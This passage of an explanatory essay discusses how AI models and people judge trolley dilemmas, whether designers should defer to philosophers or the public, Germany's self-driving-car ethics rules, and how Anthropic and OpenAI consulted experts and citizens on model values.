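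Newer models may be more consistent. The five models Madur tested gave the same verdict on both versions in at least nine of ten pairs of reworded scenarios, though those rewordings may have been milder. Turning on the models' reasoning mode changed 1% to 9% of their verdicts, so extra reasoning affected the models about as little as it usually affects people.

A refusal to push can also come from a general preference for doing nothing. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *OMIT the Action* by describing each situation in two ways. In one pair, a friend either waits for permission to put down a badly injured deer or will do it unless someone stops him. A model that consistently favors putting the deer down would give permission in the first version and not intervene in the second. Eight models recommended inaction in both versions in 6% to 55% of the 218 scenarios. The researchers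 had chosen scenarios likely to produce this inconsistency, and the average rate was less than half as high in the scenarios they rejected. But they also cite a 2025 study that found a stronger preference for inaction in models than in people.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that moral dilemmas can't measure how ethical an AI system is, because there is no agreed set of correct answers to score it against. They would rather ask which values a system reflects and whose values they are.

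### How models' verdicts affect people's

These answers matter partly because people follow them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, showed 1,269 Americans advice about sacrificing one person to save five, then asked whether it was right to push the man off the footbridge. Of those who saw ChatGPT's advice with an argument for the sacrifice, 70% said pushing was right, compared with 27% of those who saw ChatGPT's advice with an argument against it. Giving the recommendation without an argument made no significant difference.

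Nobody in the experiment judged the case without advice, so we can't tell how far either recommendation moved people from their own view. But the 43-point difference is almost twice the gap between philosophers and the Moral Machine's visitors. It also creates a problem for anyone who hopes to base a model's values on public opinion, because if enough people take moral advice from models, surveys will partly measure the effect of earlier models' advice.

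### The case for deferring to experts

The best argument for relying on moral experts is that majorities have been terribly wrong. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, point out that people once widely accepted the subordination of women and the superiority of white people, and that careful moral reasoning may have overturned such views. AI systems built two centuries ago with the public's values would have defended slavery. Experts have the time to look for such prejudices, and they know the arguments on each side. The philosopher John Harris even calls the Moral Machine's survey of preferences about self-driving cars useless.

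Choosing which experts to follow is difficult because utilitarians and Kantians disagree about the footbridge, and a developer could pick the philosophers who already share its opinions. Savulescu and colleagues add that moral theories rest partly on intuitions about cases. Deferring to theory may therefore exchange the tyranny of the majority for what they call "the tyranny of the unusual few", because the intuitions behind the theory may come from a few people with unusual lives.

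The public may not accept philosophers as moral experts either. In *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, Schmittat and Burgmer asked 47 people to name groups or professions they considered moral experts. Of the 116 answers, 39 were religious figures or institutions, 24 were judges, police officers and other legal officials, and 8 were philosophers. Only 38% of participants were sure that moral expertise exists.

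In a larger study, 287 people divided 100 points between virtuous character and formal qualifications to show how much of each they thought an expert should have. They gave character about 60 points for moral experts and about 30 for medical experts. In another study, people saw philosophers as less virtuous and less concerned for others than moral experts. The participants came from an American website for paid tasks, so other groups may think differently.

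People's preference for moral experts of good character doesn't settle who judges well, since people can reason well or badly whatever their character. But the preference makes some sense when nobody can check the answers. A patient can find out whether a surgeon's operations succeed, whereas someone who takes moral advice has to trust that the adviser is looking for the right answer rather than the most convenient one. This is a reasonable concern about philosophers whom an AI company pays.

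### The case for letting the public decide

The opposite view is that the public's judgement should bind designers, because the public will have to live with the systems. Even a wise decision can lack legitimacy, the authority that gives people a reason to accept a decision they disagree with. Savulescu and colleagues note that in a democracy a law can be legitimate without popular support if citizens took part in making it, for instance by electing the people who passed it. Nobody elects the staff of an AI company, so its decisions can't gain legitimacy this way.

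Public opinion can also be evidence about what is right. If people in very different cultures share an intuition, and nobody can trace it to a prejudice, that is some reason to trust it. Philosophers who rely on their own intuitions about cases have little basis for dismissing everyone else's, especially when the order and wording of the cases affect philosophers' intuitions too.

But some preferences should not count, however popular they are. Savulescu and colleagues expect that many people, if surveyed, would want a car to save members of their own ethnic group first. People also want rules for others that they would not choose for themselves. In earlier research by the Moral Machine team, 76% of participants preferred self-driving cars to save the most lives in a crash, but participants were much less willing to buy a car that might sacrifice its passengers than one that would protect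 them.

It is also unclear which public should decide. Verdicts on the footbridge case vary widely between countries, and companies sell the same model in many of them. A vote on general principles would avoid some of this variation, but Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu argue in *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making* that referendum results are often too coarse to capture the reasons behind people's preferences.

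### Combining the two

Savulescu and colleagues propose a method that uses both. It adapts John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Their collective version begins with survey data instead of one person's judgements:

1. Researchers collect the public's judgements and screen them. They discard results that depend on wording, order or mood, make sure that participants understood the question and had time to think, and check that the sample represents the population.
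2. Policymakers, ethicists, other experts and members of the public compare what remains with the main moral theories. A judgement gains support from each theory it fits. If most reasonable theories reject it, they drop it, however popular it is.
3. They recommend a policy, which then goes through the normal democratic process.

The trolley cases are a good test of this method. Most existing surveys would fail the screening, because their participants chose to visit a website or saw the cases in an order that affects the answers. But if better surveys produced similar results, a policy of turning the trolley in the switch case would do well, because most people favour it, utilitarians require it, and many deontologists allow it.

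The footbridge case is harder because utilitarianism favours pushing and Kant's ethics forbids it. Savulescu and colleagues also consider a simplified contractualism, on which the right policy is the one people would choose if they did not know who they would be in the situation. Someone equally likely to be any of the six people at risk would have a 5/6 chance of surviving if the bystander pushes and a 1/6 chance if not, so this version favours pushing too. Two of the three theories would therefore support pushing, which most people reject in three of the four surveys. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a common intuition that some theories support and others reject. They suggest giving more weight to the theories that best reflect the public's views, an approach that would probably favour refusing to push.

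The result also depends on which theories the deliberators include. If they added a second theory based on rights, the count would be two against two. So someone still has to judge which moral theories are reasonable, which brings back part of the original question about experts. The method's main advantage is that the people judging must do so openly and with access to evidence about what everyone else thinks.

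### What each explanation would mean for designers

If philosophical training makes people better at judging dilemmas, designers have a reason to defer to philosophers. The evidence that it does is thin, and even strong evidence would not be enough on its own to justify deferring to them. Economists know more about taxes than most voters, but voters still choose the government. Even a philosopher who judged every dilemma correctly would have no right to impose those verdicts on people who had never agreed to it. But the public doesn't have to decide every case itself for the decisions to be legitimate. Citizens let regulators decide which medicines are safe, and they could give a panel of philosophers a similar role. Proof that philosophers judge dilemmas better would be a good reason to do so.

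Socialisation removes that reason to defer, but it doesn't show that the answer philosophers have learned is wrong. Most people believe that the earth goes round the sun because a teacher told them, and they are right. Astronomers have checked that belief independently, but the closest thing to such a check in ethics is the quality of the arguments. So designers should read Thomson's arguments and the replies to them, and give less weight to how many philosophers agree with her.

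Philosophers may instead judge differently because philosophy attracts people who already did. That would make them unrepresentative, but selection can be useful, as it is when medical schools choose their students. Philosophers' verdicts might be better if the field attracts people who notice bad arguments, though nobody has shown that they are. The Moral Machine's visitors also selected themselves, so self-selection gives designers no reason to prefer that sample to the philosophers.

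If reflection explains the difference, designers may want to know what the public would think after reflecting. They could try to find out by bringing together a representative group of citizens for several days to hear the arguments. This appeals to people on both sides because it respects the public and still requires careful thought. But whoever chooses the speakers and the reading has a great deal of influence, as the one-sided classes on eating meat suggest. A designer who skips the meeting and guesses what a thoughtful public would say will be tempted to guess that it would agree with the designer. The citizens may also still disagree at the end, since philosophers have reflected on the footbridge for decades and are still divided.

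Finally, much of the apparent gap may come from the questionnaires. If so, designers rarely have to choose between philosophers and the public on these two cases, since most people in both groups would turn the trolley and most would probably refuse to push. But the minorities in each group are large, and someone still has to decide what a model should tell them. Agreement about trolleys also doesn't guarantee agreement elsewhere. Bioethicists, for example, oppose paying organ donors more than the public does. And if a change of wording can move an answer by 20 points, neither group's verdicts are stable enough for designers to copy.

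### Germany's rule on age

Self-driving cars have already forced a government to choose between survey results and the advice of a committee. In its main experiment, the Moral Machine asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Savulescu and colleagues list the nine preferences that emerged, from strongest to weakest:

1. humans over animals
2. more people over fewer
3. the young over the old
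4. people obeying the law over people breaking it
5. people of high social status over people of low status
6. people of a healthy weight over overweight people
7. women over men
8. pedestrians over passengers
9. staying on course over swerving

The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries and stronger in a group that included Central and South America.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving had already taken the opposite view on age in 2017. Its 14 members, appointed by the transport minister and led by a former constitutional judge, included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the head of a consumer organisation. The commission's ninth rule prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. Germany's law on autonomous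 driving has included a similar ban since 2021.

The commission was not a panel of philosophers, and philosophers disagree about whether age should matter, so this is not simply a clash between expert ethics and public opinion. Utilitarians would usually save the younger person, who has more life left to enjoy. Savulescu and colleagues take the German rule to reflect a Kantian view, on which everyone has the same dignity and nobody's rights may be traded for someone else's benefit.

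Contractualism could support either side. Imagine that a car must hit either a woman of 20, who would otherwise live another 60 years, or a man of 80, who would live another 8. Someone who has an equal chance of being either person can expect 17 more years of life if the car chooses at random and 30 if it always spares the younger person. The chance of surviving is one-half under both rules. A person who cares about years of life will choose the rule that spares the younger person, but one who thinks everyone should have the same chance, whatever their age, will choose the random rule.

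The commission accepted that manufacturers might program cars to injure as few people as possible, provided that this lowers the risk to every road user equally. Nobody knows before an accident who the victim will be, so the rule is in everyone's interest. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. A rule that spares the young fails this test at any given moment, because it makes the roads more dangerous for people who are already old. It might pass over a whole lifetime, since everyone who reaches 80 was once 20 and would have had the protection then. But people who are 80 when the cars arrive would face the added danger without ever having had the protection. The lifetime argument can't support sparing women over men, because most people remain the same sex all their lives. That preference is also wrong under all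 three theories, so there is a much clearer case for overruling the public on it.

There is also some doubt about what the public's preference for the young means. Savulescu and colleagues think it is robust. Although the visitors were mostly young men, about 490,000 people gave details about themselves, and no difference in age, gender, education, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences. That is good evidence about differences among the visitors, but it can't show the views of people who would never visit such a site. The visitors also chose between two outcomes of a particular crash. Someone who would save a child rather than a pensioner could still object to a car that classifies pedestrians by age, just as many people have a view about which patient deserves a kidney but would not want it written into law.

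The commission departed further from both philosophers and the public on whether the number of lives saved can justify a sacrifice. It held that nobody may sacrifice one person to save several, and that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. These rules seem to forbid turning the trolley in the switch case, though most philosophers and most of the Moral Machine's German participants favour turning it. When several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save, the commission thought that minimising deaths might be reasonable, but its members could not agree.

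TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, carries the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". Programmers can't entirely avoid this, because a car that always brakes and stays in its lane also determines who gets hit, though without taking anyone's age into account. Perhaps the best defence of the German rule is that people can prefer it to machines that rank them, even while accepting that it will sometimes lead to a young person's death.

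### What developers do

Two of the leading AI companies have drawn on both philosophers and the public. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which describes the values and character it wants them to have. Its main author, Amanda Askell, is a philosopher, as is Joe Carlsmith, who wrote significant parts of it. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to remain uncertain between moral views rather than commit to one theory, and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other, which is essentially reflective equilibrium.

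It also holds that Claude should keep to basic norms that most people share, and should suspect its own reasoning if it leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with them. Claude would presumably have to suspect a clever argument for killing one person to save five, even if it could find no mistake in it. This protects people from a model that has reasoned its way to something terrible, but the same rule would have protected some of the prejudices of earlier centuries if those had been the norms most people shared.

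Anthropic had asked the public more directly in 2023. With the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, it invited about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for an AI system and vote on them. The resulting list overlapped by roughly half with the company's own principles, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on it. The company later added one principle from this research, about respecting the rights of disabled people, to Claude 3's constitution.

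OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In August 2025 it reported asking more than 1,000 people around the world to compare possible answers to sensitive questions. Their preferences mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and left others unchanged.

Neither exercise bound the company that ran it. Anthropic and OpenAI chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided what to adopt. Savulescu and colleagues, by contrast, intended their method to produce proposals that a democratic process could reject. A thousand people can represent American adults reasonably well, but not the rest of the world, where most of the people affected by these models live.
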